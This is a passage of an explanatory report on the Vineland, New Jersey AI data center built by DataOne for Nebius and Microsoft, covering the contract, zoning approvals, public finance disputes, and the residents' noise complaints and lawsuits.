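# The Vineland AI data center and New Jersey's town bans on data centers

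## What is being built in Vineland, by whom and for whom

The Vineland AI data center is under construction in Vineland, a farming city in southern New Jersey. DataOne, a French company, is building it for Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam. Nebius will use it to supply Microsoft with computing power under a contract worth about $17.4 billion. The planned capacity is 300 megawatts (MW), a measure of electric power. The industry calls data centers this large "hyperscale", a term that usually applies to those drawing 100 MW or more. In 2026, residents protested against the project over noise, water and power, and more than 120 New Jersey towns passed local laws banning data centers.

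Vineland lies in Cumberland County, about 40 miles from Philadelphia. Nearly 14% of its residents live below the poverty line, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A massive and controversial AI data center is under construction in South Jersey*. The site covers about 107 acres at the corner of South Lincoln and Sheridan avenues, according to *DataOne*, an entry in the industry directory Baxtel. It is a former sand mine, according to *This N.J. farming town is fighting back*, a news article that the Winder for Congress campaign reposted. The Philadelphia Inquirer calls it a former private industrial park, and it may well have been both. Houses and commercial farmland surround it, and the radio station New Jersey 101.5 reports that the nearest sensitive wetlands are about 200 feet away. DataOne's chief executive, Charles-Antoine Beyney, said in WHYY's *Vineland residents are protesting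 AI data center as concerns mount over noise* that the company had bought most of the homes a few hundred feet from the facility and that its employees would live in them.

An AI data center houses thousands of processors that work together to train AI models or answer users' requests. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many simple calculations at once. They run day and night because customers want to use all the capacity they have paid for and idle chips earn nothing. Running at 300 MW for a day would use 7,200 MWh of electricity.

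Almost all of that electricity ends up as heat, so the cooling has to run whenever the chips do. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks data centers from satellite images, estimates in *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* (2026) that the first part of the Vineland site needs 70 MW, of which 50 MW is for the computing equipment and 20 MW is for cooling and other overheads. Missing chillers can also delay an otherwise finished hall. In December 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis found from satellite images that DataOne had not yet installed the chillers for the second half of that first 50 MW, so the phase as a whole was not yet in operation.

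### The chain of companies

DataOne owns the site and the building. It grew out of an older company, BSO, which Beyney founded with Michael Ourabah, and it set up a venture called DataOne USA for its work in the United States. Beyney's business strategy depends on building quickly. According to CRN's *DataOne Cements Speedy Data Center Build With Precast Concrete Forms*, he thinks factory-cast concrete sections can cut a data center's construction time from a year to a few months. Nebius' *We're introducing the 300 MW New Jersey region and expanding to Iceland* gave a target of 20 weeks for Vineland.

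The concrete comes from Northeast Precast, a Vineland manufacturer that leads the construction. In March 2025 it also took a minority stake in DataOne USA for an undisclosed sum, according to the two companies' press release in Telecom Ramblings (2025). In Data Center Dynamics' *DataOne secures investment from US concrete firm*, Beyney thanked two property brokers for an introduction that had brought him both the land and the partnership, which suggests that the two came about together.

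Northeast Precast's chief executive, John Ruga, also planned a nearby golf course, which he then developed with baseball player Mike Trout and golfer Tiger Woods. Some local accounts describe the data center as replacing the golf course, but Winder for Congress' *How a Data Center Tore Vineland's Public and Government Apart*, another reposted article, places the data center on industrial land less than a mile from the course.

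Nebius, the tenant, was part of the Russian internet company Yandex until 2024 and now trades on Nasdaq. On a website for Vineland residents, Nebius describes the facility as "build-to-suit", meaning the landlord builds it to one tenant's design. DataOne builds, owns and runs the building, while Nebius installs and runs the servers and GPUs inside it, which is why some reports call DataOne the operator and others Nebius. Nebius expects the site to provide about 1,000 jobs during construction and about 200 permanent jobs.

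Microsoft, the last company in the chain, buys exclusive use of chips that Nebius owns. It neither owns nor rents the building. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft-backed AI data center faces backlash over 62 unpermitted gas turbines* puts the order at around 100,000 Nvidia GB300 processors. SJ Climate News, a local outlet, names Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, as one of the products the chips will support.

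### The contract between Nebius and Microsoft

Nebius and Microsoft signed their agreement on September 8, 2025, and Nebius disclosed the main terms that day in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, *Form 6-K* (2025). Over a five-year term, Nebius will give Microsoft access to dedicated GPU capacity at Vineland, delivered in batches during 2025 and 2026. The agreement is worth about $17.4 billion through 2031. Microsoft may order more services or capacity, which would raise the total to about $19.4 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Nebius Soars 53% as Microsoft Deal Validates Russian Breakup* (2025) reports that Nebius' share price jumped the next day.

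The $17.4 billion depends on Nebius delivering the capacity. If a tranche of capacity is late, Nebius owes liquidated damages, which are compensation agreed in advance. If the tranche is still late after a grace period and Nebius cannot offer capacity elsewhere, Microsoft may cancel that tranche. Either company may end the whole agreement if the other commits a serious breach and does not fix it within 60 days.

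Microsoft has committed about $17.39 billion across nine tranches, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026), which is based on Nebius's annual report of April 30, 2026. Roughly $6.96 billion of that, or 40%, is due upfront, apparently in stages as capacity comes into service, and Nebius bills the rest monthly through October 2031. Microsoft can claim service credits or cancel a tranche if the machines are out of service too often, which is a large part of why an uninterrupted power supply matters to all the companies involved.

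Nebius handed over the first tranche in November 2025 and the second in February 2026. In a letter to shareholders on November 12, 2026, it postponed the remaining deliveries to the second quarter of 2027, after DataOne began retiring some of the temporary generators on the site. Scott (2026), in *Federal Lawsuit Over Generators*, gives the end of June 2027 as the deadline for the last tranches and points out that Nebius is vulnerable because it has promised Microsoft a timetable that depends on power equipment it does not own. IREN, another Microsoft supplier, is also late, but it controls the power at its own sites.

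The contract pays for about five years' use of working computers. People often mistake its value for the price of the building. Tom's Hardware, for instance, ran a headline about a "$19.4B facility", but that figure is the contract's upper limit with every option included. Nebius has to cover the processors, the rent and its other costs from this money before it makes any profit. In its press release on the deal, Nebius (2025) said it planned to finance the investment partly from Microsoft's payments and partly by borrowing against the contract.

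Much less is public about the cost of building the site. Epoch AI estimates a capital cost of $1.9 billion for the computing capacity in operation by the summer of 2026, which is only a fraction of the plan. Chips will make up much of the total cost. Beyney, defending the safety of a planned gas tank, told WHYY that the company would not put "tens of billions of GPUs and data" beside something dangerous.

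### How big it is

Published figures for the floor area differ by a factor of more than three. The Philadelphia Inquirer gave 2.4 million square feet in January 2026, and the article that Winder for Congress reposted gave 2.6 million. In February, the Sierra Club (2026), an environmental group, described a site plan with six buildings of 220,000 square feet each. That comes to 1.32 million square feet, or 2.64 million if each building had two floors of that size, which may explain the 2.6 million figure.

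DataOne has since reduced the plan from 2.4 million square feet to fewer than 718,000, WHYY reported. The Vineland Planning Board's *Legal Notice* (2026), published before a hearing on August 17, 2026, confirms the smaller figure. It lists everything DataOne wanted to build, including the two data center buildings, which total 717,602 square feet.

| Part of the August 2026 plan | Square feet |
|---|---|
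| Phase 1 data center building | 129,622 |
| Phase 2 data center building, on two floors | 587,980 |
| Nine areas for fuel cells, all levels counted | 916,778 |
| "Megabay" structures, in two areas | 161,896 |
| Chiller building | 92,466 |
| Tank for liquefied natural gas (LNG) and related equipment | 8,660 |
| Water treatment plant | 6,750 |
| Total | 1,904,152 |

Fuel cells turn natural gas into electricity by a chemical reaction, without burning it, and in this plan they take up more room than the computers. So the smaller figure is right for the data center buildings, but it leaves out most of what neighbors will see. Even with every listed structure included, the total is about half a million square feet short of 2.4 million, which was the figure for a plan DataOne has dropped.

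The power figures are less clear. The 300 MW figure comes from Nebius, which on March 5, 2025 announced a New Jersey data center with a design capacity of "up to 300 MW", to be built in phases (Nebius, 2025). That same month, CRN reported that the first stage would be 100 MW, and that the site would reach the full 300 MW by the end of 2026 and could eventually reach 1,000 MW.

The 350 MW figure appears in WHYY's report on the protests. According to that report, the facility generates 85% of its power and takes the other 15% from Vineland Municipal Utilities and Atlantic City Electric. Since 85% of 350 MW is 297.5 MW, 350 MW is probably the total supply and about 300 MW the part that DataOne generates on site.

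The gas engines in the plan at that time fit this reading. Sierra Club counted 36 engines with a combined 403 MW, or about 11.2 MW each. WHYY counted 32, including five for backup, and at 11.2 MW each the other 27 would produce about 302 MW. This is still only an inference, because Nebius gave 300 MW as the capacity of the data center, not of its generators. By August, when the planning board voted on the second phase, WHYY's *Vineland planning board approves 2nd phase of 300-megawatt data center plan* had gone back to 300 MW, which is the safer figure to use.

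Two other figures in circulation are the power plant's potential output with every unit running, 403 MW for the engines and 328 MW for the fuel cells that replaced them in the plan. Both are higher than 300 MW because an operator without a full connection to the public grid needs some spare capacity.

The site is very large for its surroundings on any of these figures. SJ Climate News estimates that 350 MW is nearly double the electrical capacity of the entire city of Vineland. Most of the site's capacity was still to come in the summer of 2026. Epoch AI saw more chillers on the ground in satellite images from July, but none of the new ones appeared to be connected, and it kept its estimate of the computing load at 50 MW, a sixth of the planned 300 MW.

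### Who decides what

More than one public body in New Jersey decides whether a data center goes ahead. A city council passes local laws, including the zoning rules that set which land uses are allowed where. It can therefore pass a ban ordinance, which prohibits data centers in all or part of a town. In Vineland, the tax agreement with DataOne was also the council's decision. The planning board decides only whether a particular layout of buildings and equipment meets the local land-use rules, and grants site plan approval if it does. A board has little room to refuse a plan that follows the rules merely because neighbors object, which helps explain why crowded hearings so often end in approval. Vineland's board approved DataOne's second phase by 8 votes to 1. The city can also halt work that runs ahead of an approval, and WHYY's *City of Vineland, N.J. issues stop-work order to parts of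 data center* describes it doing so at this site.

Other authorities handle noise and pollution. The county health department investigates noise complaints using state limits. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) issues air and water permits and can fine a company that operates without them, so a developer with every local approval may still have no right to start a generator. Towns get their zoning powers from state law, and the legislature could widen or narrow those powers. A statewide ban or moratorium (a temporary halt to new approvals) would normally need the legislature's vote and the governor's signature.

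## How the project was approved before most residents knew of it, 2024 to January 2026

Vineland's planning board first approved a data center on the Lincoln Avenue site in the summer of 2024, when the project had no tenant. Residents began filling council meetings to ask about it in November 2025, the same month Nebius delivered the first computing capacity there to Microsoft. Most of the decisions that made the approval possible were older ones about a sand mine, a concrete company and a golf course.

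### How the land reached its owner

Sand mining began on the site in the 1920s and was busiest from the 1960s to the 1990s, according to the Pinelands Alliance's *Data Centers Invading NJ Through Redevelopment Loophole*. The Alliance, an environmental group, works to protect the Pinelands, a forested region of southern New Jersey. In 2012 and 2013 the city's zoning board approved an arena, a waterpark and a hotel on the land.

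By 2018 the city and the Cumberland County Improvement Authority, a county development agency, had jointly bought the land for redevelopment, according to the City of Vineland's *Resolution Authorizing the Execution of a Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2018). Under the resolution, the city would sell an adjoining lot to the authority for $1. The authority had a buyer ready to pay $200,000 for the lot, and the proceeds would go toward the redevelopment. The resolution does not name the buyer. One of the two lots in the 2024 data center application has the same number as the lot in the resolution. The City of Vineland's *Multi-Party Agreement* (2018) also set out a plan for the city, the county and the authority to extend Burns Avenue as part of the redevelopment.

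The county sold the land to John Ruga, chief executive of Northeast Precast, according to the Sierra Club, which gives no date or price. The sale probably took place in 2018 or 2019, because the planning board approved a factory for Ruga's concrete business on part of the land in March 2019. In 2022 the city prepared to sell his property company, NEP Real Estate, about 5.8 more acres beside a city substation. The City of Vineland's *An Ordinance Authorizing Pursuant to Local Lands and Buildings Law* (2022) gives a price of $55,000 an acre, about $318,000 in all, which was $5,000 an acre more than the city usually charged for industrial land. A subdivision that November added part of the substation lot to the lot where the data center now stands.

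### Two golf courses

Local accounts of the golf course conflict because Ruga was involved in two courses. Trout National, his private club with Mike Trout and Tiger Woods, opened nearby in spring 2026. Silica Sands was a nine-hole course on the data center site.

The City of Vineland's *Ordinance Amending Ordinance 2017-73* (2020) allowed a nine-hole golf course at Silica Sands, along with a clubhouse, a cigar lounge, a gunsmith, a shooting range and a soccer field. By February 2022 NEP Real Estate wanted to use the land for industry instead and asked the council to rezone it. The council referred the request to the planning board on March 8, and the board recommended it the next day, according to the City of Vineland's *Ordinance Adopting the Findings and Conclusions of Resolution 6499* (2022). Kathleen Hicks, the city's supervising planner, argued that land near the Route 55 interchanges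 was scarce and best suited to businesses that depend on trucks, though a data center hardly depends on them. Ruga later defended the project on the opposite ground, saying in Bisnow's *High-End Golf Course, Controversial Data Center Continue Development Wave In Vineland* that he had turned down distribution centers for the parcel because of the traffic they would bring.

Ruga built the golf course anyway. In August 2023 his lawyer told the planning board that the plans included a nine-hole course for the public. Aerial images on the Pinelands Alliance page show a finished course in 2023 and a data center in its place in 2025. The Chamber of Commerce held an event at the course on October 4, 2024, about two months after the planning board put its approval of the data center in writing.

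Scott Montgomery, whose backyard borders the land, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that neighbors had expected a nine-hole public golf course there. He learned about the data center in the summer of 2025, after his son complained of a steady noise like helicopters.

### How a town can rewrite the rules for one site

New Jersey's Local Redevelopment and Housing Law lets a town write separate rules for a particular area. The council first asks the planning board to investigate whether the area meets the law's criteria. If the board finds that it does, the council can declare the area "in need of redevelopment" and then adopt a redevelopment plan by ordinance. The plan is an overlay whose rules replace the ordinary zoning on those lots. A developer whose proposal fits the plan still needs site plan approval, but the town doesn't have to decide again whether to allow that kind of building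 there.

Vineland's council ordered its investigation in October 2015 and declared the former mine a redevelopment area in January 2016. It adopted the plan through the City of Vineland's *Ordinance Adopting the Energy and Minerals Condemnation Redevelopment Plan* (2017). "Condemnation" here means the city could also force owners in the area to sell. Ruga's company had the plan amended several times. The largest change came in 2023, when the company asked to add adjoining land.

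The Vineland Planning Board's *Planning Board Minutes* (2023) show how broad the criteria are. The company's planner, Tiffany Morrissey, testified that the larger area no longer met two of the criteria that parts of the mine had met in 2015. It still qualified under two others because part of it lay in an Urban Enterprise Zone, a distressed area where the state gives businesses tax breaks, and building there matched the state's "smart growth" policy. The law also lets a town include sound property if the redevelopment needs it. Here, that was part of a farm, with a rented house that the owner would demolish.

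The 2023 amendment raised the height limit in the industrial-business zone to 70 feet and let buildings and paving cover up to 80% of the ground. The plan would override any part of the city's code that conflicted with it. The amendment also permitted 11 more uses, including paintball manufacturing, a distillery and an arcade, but data centers were not among them.

According to the Pinelands Alliance, people who live within 200 feet of a site get no individual notice when a town adopts or amends a redevelopment plan. They are notified only when a developer applies to build a specific project, and by then officials often tell them it is too late to object because the rules have already changed. The Alliance calls this a loophole because an amendment that looks ordinary can decide how land will be used before neighbors have a specific project to respond to. In nearby Monroe Township, it says,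 the only notice of one earlier plan was a newspaper advertisement that cost $64.64.

The criticism fits Monroe better than Vineland. Monroe's council added "data centers" to a redevelopment plan in March 2025. In Vineland, the data center probably qualified under the general industrial zoning, since the planning board later noted that the revised project needed no variances (exceptions to the zoning rules). Some neighbors also knew about the 2023 amendment. One woman who lived across from the area asked the board about wetlands and flooding, and Morrissey replied that any development would need a site plan and DEP approval. The minutes don't mention a data center, so the neighbors had no reason to object to one.

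### The approvals of 2024 and 2025

The first data center application came before the Vineland Planning Board at a special meeting on June 26, 2024, as the only item on the agenda (*Agenda Special Planning Board*, 2024). Sources date the approval differently. The Sierra Club gives June, later planning board minutes put the company's appearance in July, and the Pinelands Alliance dates the written resolution to August 8. The board most likely voted in June and adopted the resolution in August, because New Jersey boards commonly put a decision in writing at a later meeting. The resolution allowed construction in four phases over 12 years.

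The board had required NEP Real Estate to merge the two lots before it could get building permits. On February 12, 2025, the board voted 8 to 0 to let the company wait until the buildings were ready for occupation, according to the Vineland Planning Board's *Planning Board Minutes* (2025). Construction began within months. The Sierra Club dates the start to early 2025, while the Alliance puts it after Nebius' announcement that March.

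DataOne appears in the planning record on June 26, 2025, a year to the day after the first hearing. Ruga's company had found a tenant, and its lawyer asked the board to approve a redesigned campus, as the Vineland Planning Board's *Planning Board Minutes* (2025) describe. The changes were large:

| | 2024 plan | June 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | None | A "European-based AI company" |
| Data center buildings | Six | Two |
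| Data center floor area | 2,647,628 sq ft | 2,547,754 sq ft |
| Separate office building | 169,348 sq ft | None |
| Parking | Four-story garage | 135 spaces |
| Power generation buildings | None | Three |
| Phases | Four | Three |

The widely repeated figure of 2.6 million square feet evidently comes from the 2024 plan. The 2.4 million figure may come from the 2025 meeting, where the board's engineer described the two buildings as 1.26 million and 1.16 million square feet.

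The power buildings changed the project more than the smaller floor area did. They would burn natural gas and, according to the minutes, let the site generate more electricity than the whole city was using. The applicant also described closed-loop cooling, walls up to 14 feet high and armed guards around the clock. The board approved the plan 5 to 0. The meeting ended at 7:05 p.m., 65 minutes after the preliminary session opened, and the minutes record no public speakers or questions from board members. A written resolution followed on July 9, with conditions that included irrigating the lawns and planting 36 shade trees.

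The minutes cite a public notice given on December 17, 2024, which the board posted on the bulletin board in City Hall and mailed to the city clerk, its own members and a local newspaper, the Daily Journal. The minutes of the February meeting cite the same notice, so it was probably a general announcement of the board's meetings and is unlikely to have described the new power plant. According to the Alliance, neighbors within 200 feet should receive individual notices at this stage, but the minutes do not mention any. When DataOne returned with another revision in March 2026, the Vineland Planning Board's *Notice of Special Meeting* (2026) covered only that application and listed the main buildings with their sizes.

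The Pinelands Alliance reviewed the city's records and wrote in *A Town Hall Too Late* (2026) that they contained no questions about the project's effects on the community. Minutes are summaries and can leave questions out. But the 2025 minutes cover the shape of the stormwater basins and the number of shade trees, so a discussion of noise or air pollution would probably appear in them too. DataOne did not publish an environmental impact statement until February 24, 2026, when the first part of the site was already running.

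### The city loan

Zac Landicini, a research scientist and lifelong Vineland resident, was among those who learned of the project after work had begun. He helped found Sustain South Jersey, a local group that pressed the city for information. SJ Climate News reported that a proposal to lend the developer more than $6 million of public money for construction cranes brought large crowds to the council.

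Vineland keeps a revolving loan fund for businesses in its Urban Enterprise Zone. The fund can cover up to 30% of a project, one local developer told Bisnow. The council postponed its first vote on the DataOne loan and took it up again on December 23, 2025. At that meeting 48 people spoke, according to an article reposted by Winder for Congress, the campaign of a candidate who opposed the city's handling of the project. Residents asked about the environment, utilities and the lack of notice. Representatives of a laborers' union were worried about jobs and wages on the project. Northeast Precast, DataOne's partner, is non-union. One man, Patrick McGrory, spoke in favor.

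The city's law director, Richard Tonetta, then spent 15 minutes answering what he called misinformation. The council approved the loan on its consent agenda, a single vote on items it considers "routine and non-controversial", even though 48 people had spoken. Security guards escorted the members out of the building. Council president Paul Spinelli said the council had to pass measures like this one or risk a lawsuit from DataOne.

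In January, DataOne's chief executive, Beyney, announced that the company had turned down the loan of nearly $6.2 million because of the opposition. "That's a shame," he said, "but we follow the people." By his figures, the city lost about $450,000 in interest. Bisnow later reported that the developers had received the loan, but The Philadelphia Inquirer and the Pinelands Alliance both report that DataOne declined it, and the Alliance, a critic of the project, had no reason to favor the company. Construction went on without the loan, so the project evidently did not depend on it.

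### The tax agreement

Later in January 2026, the council approved a five-year local tax exemption for DataOne, separate from any state tax credit. The Inquirer had described the proposal as a PILOT (payment in lieu of taxes), under which the company would get a tax break on the new construction and make set payments to the city instead.

Neither the Inquirer nor the Sierra Club gives the size of the payments or the assessed value of the buildings, and the city's gain or loss depends on both. One side compares the payments with what a former sand mine would bring in, so almost any amount is new money for Vineland. The Sierra Club compares them with the full tax on a finished data center and calls the arrangement a "sweetheart" deal.

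The timing supports the Sierra Club's comparison. A town usually offers an exemption to attract a building that might otherwise go elsewhere, but DataOne had been building for most of a year when the council voted and was unlikely to leave. The exemption could still have influenced its choice of Vineland if officials had promised it beforehand. DataOne says it will become one of the city's largest taxpayers, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center makes case for on-site power generation during 6-hour hearing*. That may well be true even with the exemption, which is temporary.

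### The town hall of January 21, 2026

DataOne held its first large meeting with residents on Wednesday, January 21, 2026, at the Landis Theater in Vineland. CBS News' *At town hall on proposed data center in South Jersey* describes the same meeting, although it has no date and calls the data center "proposed". It places the event on a Wednesday night and, like the Inquirer, quotes Beyney saying that most data centers being built today "suck, big time".

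More than 100 people came. It was not a formal public meeting, and the city could not have voted on anything there. Beyney stayed for about three hours, answering questions that residents had submitted in advance and then questions from the audience. He promised that the data center would generate most of its own power from natural gas, draw almost no local water, meet the state's noise limits and not affect residents' electricity bills. He also said DataOne would build a vertical farm, which grows crops indoors in stacked layers, across the street and give the produce to residents in need.

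He also promised about 200 permanent jobs. Seven months earlier, the planning board had heard an estimate of 70 to 80 workers on site. The higher number may include Nebius' staff or several shifts, but the accounts of the meeting do not explain the difference. Even 200 is a small workforce for such a large site, though people in a region that has lost factory jobs may still value the work. The closure of the Wheaton glass factory in neighboring Millville in 2006 eliminated 650 jobs.

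Beyney won over some of the audience. Steve Brown, who lives about a mile away and had been a strong critic, said Beyney had eased many of his concerns, though he could still hear a rumble from the site at night. Beyney agreed to visit and listen to it, and said the company would reduce the sound by the end of construction at the latest. Another resident, Anthony Williams, liked the promise of food and jobs and thought people should give Beyney a chance.

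When residents asked whether DataOne would keep its promises, Beyney told them, "You've got my word on that." Yuleza Negron, who was worried about the effect on a low-income city, answered that "we don't know this guy from a can of paint." The Alliance noted that nothing bound DataOne, or a later owner, to what Beyney had said on stage. Several people doubted that Cumberland County needed another farm. One resident said, "You kind of took our voice away," and asked why the company couldn't have held the meeting before it put up the building.

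### What the city could have done

Mayor Anthony Fanucci and Spinelli both supported the project, partly on economic grounds. Supporters expected jobs and tax revenue from the former mine site. Cumberland County has some of the cheapest housing in New Jersey, and Vineland has spent decades using enterprise zone money to build industrial parks and attract employers. Ruga told Bisnow that the city had a "business-friendly administration" and was the one part of South Jersey with land to develop.

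City officials also made a legal argument. They maintained that the project had met every requirement and that they could do little to change or stop it without a court challenge. Fanucci wrote that the city was listening to residents but could not always change the result. This was largely right about the site plan, because a board cannot easily turn down a plan that follows the rules. It was less convincing about the rules themselves, which the council had repeatedly amended at the landowner's request. The council also chose to grant the tax exemption, and did so after the crowds had started to appear.

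The law also did not prevent anyone from telling residents sooner. The agendas were public and Nebius had announced the site in March 2025, but the news had not spread widely. Even the Pinelands Alliance admitted it had overlooked the project until a few months before the town hall. Landicini thought the mayor should have spoken about such a large project from the beginning, and said Fanucci had told him this was not really the mayor's job. Beyney conceded that the town hall should have been held months earlier, before construction. He said he had been absorbed in making the project work: "I'm not thinking about sharing with the rest of the people."

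## The protests and the dispute over noise, from February 2026

Neighbors were complaining about noise from the Vineland site well before anyone organized a protest. Andrew and Stevi Groetsch have complained since November 2025, according to Floodlight's *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'*, and the Pinelands Alliance noted that noise was already an issue by the January town hall. In February, the complaints became part of a wider campaign. The planning board had already approved the project twice, so the campaigners focused on what was undecided, mainly the second phase and the state permits.

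### Who organized, and what they asked for

Sustain South Jersey, or Sustain SJ, led the local opposition. Zac Landicini was the only person to speak at his first council meeting about the project, in early November 2025, according to his account in *This N.J. farming town is fighting back*. By late March the group had thousands of supporters.

In February, Sustain SJ issued a joint statement with the Sierra Club and an unnamed local farmer. Sustain SJ wanted to halt work and bring in outside oversight. It objected that the site plan had changed so often that the project was hardly the same. The Sierra Club's state director, Anjuli Ramos-Busot, wanted DataOne to pay its fair share of tax and publish its energy and water use. According to the statement, the city's water utility had studied the project in 2024, decided it needed more information, and called for a ten-year engineering study.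 The public had not yet seen such a study.

Joe Kalucki, who co-owns a farm in Hammonton, did not want to stop the project, but he posted a video criticizing local officials and the area's Republican congressman, Jeff Van Drew, for their silence. He told New Jersey 101.5 that he wanted enforceable commitments on local hiring, permanent jobs and community benefits. Van Drew replied that the project had no federal component and that he had received assurances about its power supply.

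Bayly Winder, a Democrat running for Van Drew's seat, organized the best-known rally. About 100 people met in a Vineland park on a Saturday, some with protest signs, and shouted their disapproval of the city government. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The annoying buzz of our AI future is keeping Vineland awake*, a column published on April 2, puts the protest in late March, so it took place on March 21 or 28. Coverage continued into April.

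Winder called for a national moratorium on new data centers, while residents at the rally asked the city and the developers to be more open. The mayor and the council president, Paul Spinelli, declined to be interviewed by WHYY. At a public meeting early in 2026, Spinelli had reacted angrily to a question about whether city officials were profiting from the data center, and threatened to sue Winder for slander. New Jersey 101.5 pointed out that a state law lets courts quickly dismiss suits meant to silence public criticism.

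The rally came days before the planning board was due to consider the second phase. DataOne asked for a postponement, which Beyney said would give the company time to explain its plans. By late May the board had put off the hearing twice.

People had fears besides noise that spring. The site is above the Kirkwood-Cohansey aquifer, which supplies drinking water to about a million people, and farmers worried that their shallow wells would run dry. Michael Atkinson, who grows tulips and sunflowers less than two miles away, also wondered what the exhaust would do to his flowers. Landicini, who has two young children, worried about asthma. Others expected higher electricity bills or feared an explosion at the planned gas tank, which neighbor Michael Gentile called "a bomb". The city's environmental commission wrote to the planning board that DataOne's conservation plans were "experimental" and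 asked for stronger guarantees on water.

### The recording and what neighbors hear

Scott Montgomery, a 59-year-old consumer protection official, lives about half a mile from the site. In March he posted a video from his back porch in which a low hum carries across the farm fields. The video spread widely on Instagram and other platforms, and by March 13 a Philadelphia television station was reporting on the noise. Montgomery kept posting recordings, including one from the morning of April 1.

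A phone video can show what a noise is like and when it occurs, but it is poor evidence of loudness. Phones adjust their recording level automatically, and viewers choose their own volume. Small speakers also reproduce low notes badly, so the real hum may be deeper than it sounds online.

Descriptions of the noise vary, but many of them mention engines:

- Montgomery reports a hum that comes and goes, often in the dead of night, and lasts for hours at a stretch.
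- Gentile, a retired highway construction laborer, also lives about half a mile away. He compares it to a hovering helicopter or the fans at an airport.
- Tallis West, who lives off Pennsylvania Avenue and has not joined any lawsuit, told CBS News Philadelphia about loud humming around midnight that starts and stops at different times of day.
- Tiffany Leone-Vespa, about a mile away, says the noise vibrates her house. She keeps the windows shut and has hired a landscaper so that she can avoid going outside.
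- Ryan Suppi, about a mile and a half away, compares it to a loud lawn mower and says he can't get enough sleep.

The last two accounts come from WHYY's *Fight over Vineland data center noise stays alive* (November 2026). These people have a grievance, and some could receive money from a lawsuit. But they live in different places, and West had nothing obvious to gain by speaking.

### Why a low hum carries, and what the law measures

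The decibel scale is logarithmic, so an increase of 10 decibels means ten times as much sound energy, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. New Jersey sets its limits in dBA, decibels that a meter has weighted to match human hearing. Because the ear is less sensitive to low notes, the weighting subtracts about 19 decibels from a hum at 100 hertz and nothing from a whistle at 1,000 hertz. A 100-hertz hum of 65 decibels therefore counts as 46 dBA.

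New Jersey limits noise at a neighbor's property line to 65 dBA during the day and 50 dBA from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. WHYY compares 50 decibels to the sound of a quiet refrigerator. The state code also limits individual frequency bands, which can restrict a low hum that the dBA figure understates.

Distance reduces a low hum less than a high-pitched whine. Noise from a compact source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, such as from half a mile to a mile. Over half a mile, air absorbs roughly another 20 decibels of a 4,000-hertz whine, but less than 1 decibel of a 100-hertz hum. Walls and windows also block high-pitched sound better than low-pitched sound, so most of the noise that reaches a bedroom is the hum, and closing the window does little to reduce it.

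The noise is worse at night, when there is less traffic to cover it. On calm, clear nights, the air near the ground also cools faster than the air above it and bends sound back down toward the houses. A machine that runs steadily all day can therefore seem to start up after dark, which may partly explain why Montgomery hears the hum on some nights and not others. Equipment switching on and off would also make the hum come and go. The Inquirer's columnist found that not knowing when the noise would come added to the neighbors' anxiety.

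*El zumbido invisible* (Bahamonde, 2026) describes similar complaints in Vineland and two other American towns, Dowagiac and Lowell, and reports that residents lose sleep even when the data centers comply with noise rules. The argument in Vineland has often been about whether DataOne exceeded 50 dBA, but staying under that level may not resolve the neighbors' complaint that they can't sleep.

### The county's citation and DataOne's replies

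The Cumberland County Department of Health inspected the site on March 10, 2026, after repeated complaints. It issued DataOne a notice of violation for exceeding 50 decibels at night, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey Neighbors Sue Over Humming Noise From Data Center*, which cites the neighbors' lawsuit. The article doesn't give the inspector's reading, so it isn't clear how far the site was over the limit.

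Three days after the inspection, the department said it had made several visits to measure sound levels and was still working to confirm the source (Corin, 2026, *Residents raise concerns about humming noise near South Jersey data center*), so it may have taken the reading on March 10 and issued the notice later in the month. In the same report, DataOne claimed "full compliance with Vineland City noise ordinance limits" and promised more sound reduction measures. According to the Inquirer's column, the company was still denying any violation at the start of April, which is hard to reconcile with the notice unless the notice came later or DataOne disputed it.

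DataOne mainly blamed the noise on construction and said it would stop when construction ended. Beyney told WHYY that the company was adding berms (earth banks), trees and mufflers. He argued that a large Amazon warehouse would create "a hundred times more disturbance" because of its trucks. DataOne also bought most of the nearest homes, which left fewer independent neighbors close to the site.

Berms and trees reduce a high-pitched whine better than a low hum. A 100-hertz sound wave is about 11 feet long, close to the height of the site's 14-foot perimeter wall, and waves of that length bend over such barriers fairly easily. Trees block very little low-frequency sound. Mufflers can reduce the hum much more if engineers design them for its frequency and engine exhaust is the main source.

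Construction probably accounts for some of the noise, but it is a weak explanation for a steady hum at midnight. Three data rooms were already running around the clock by March, when Montgomery said, "It's not construction." Neighbors could see little over the wall. In May, the first lawsuit blamed diesel generators and cooling equipment. Attention later turned to the gas generators DataOne was using for temporary power.

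The number of those generators rose from 16 in October 2025 to 62 by June 2026, according to TechSpot's *Families who can't sleep near a New Jersey data center* (2026), which draws on the latest lawsuit. If the machines were alike and about equally far from a listener, the additional generators would raise the noise by about 6 decibels, which is clearly noticeable. DataOne now says the generators are a stopgap until much quieter fuel cells replace them. The company may be right that the noise is temporary, but it gave a different explanation in the spring.

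Complaints continued through the summer. "It never goes away," Andrew Groetsch told Floodlight in August. In September, *This NJ town's data center fight isn't over. It's already been lost* (Johnson, 2026) described a family a mile away whose daughter's windows shook from a constant mechanical hum. Residents allege that neighbors have filed more than 100 noise complaints. Accounts of the later lawsuits mention no official noise reading after March, so no public measurement shows whether the berms and mufflers helped.

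### The neighbors' lawsuits

Montgomery and Gentile sued DataOne USA on May 26, 2026, in the US District Court for the District of New Jersey. They claimed private nuisance, public nuisance and negligence on behalf of everyone living within a mile of the data center, about 1,013 households. They sought compensation, punitive damages and a court order to control the noise. *Data Centers in the Crosshairs* (2026), a briefing by Crowell & Moring, a law firm that defends companies against such claims, reports that they alleged noise levels that can exceed 48 to 60 dBA. That range runs from 2 decibels below the night limit of 50 dBA to 10 decibels above it.

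A nuisance suit doesn't require the neighbors to overturn the planning board's approval, because the approval doesn't give DataOne a right to disturb people's homes. But each claim has its own requirements:

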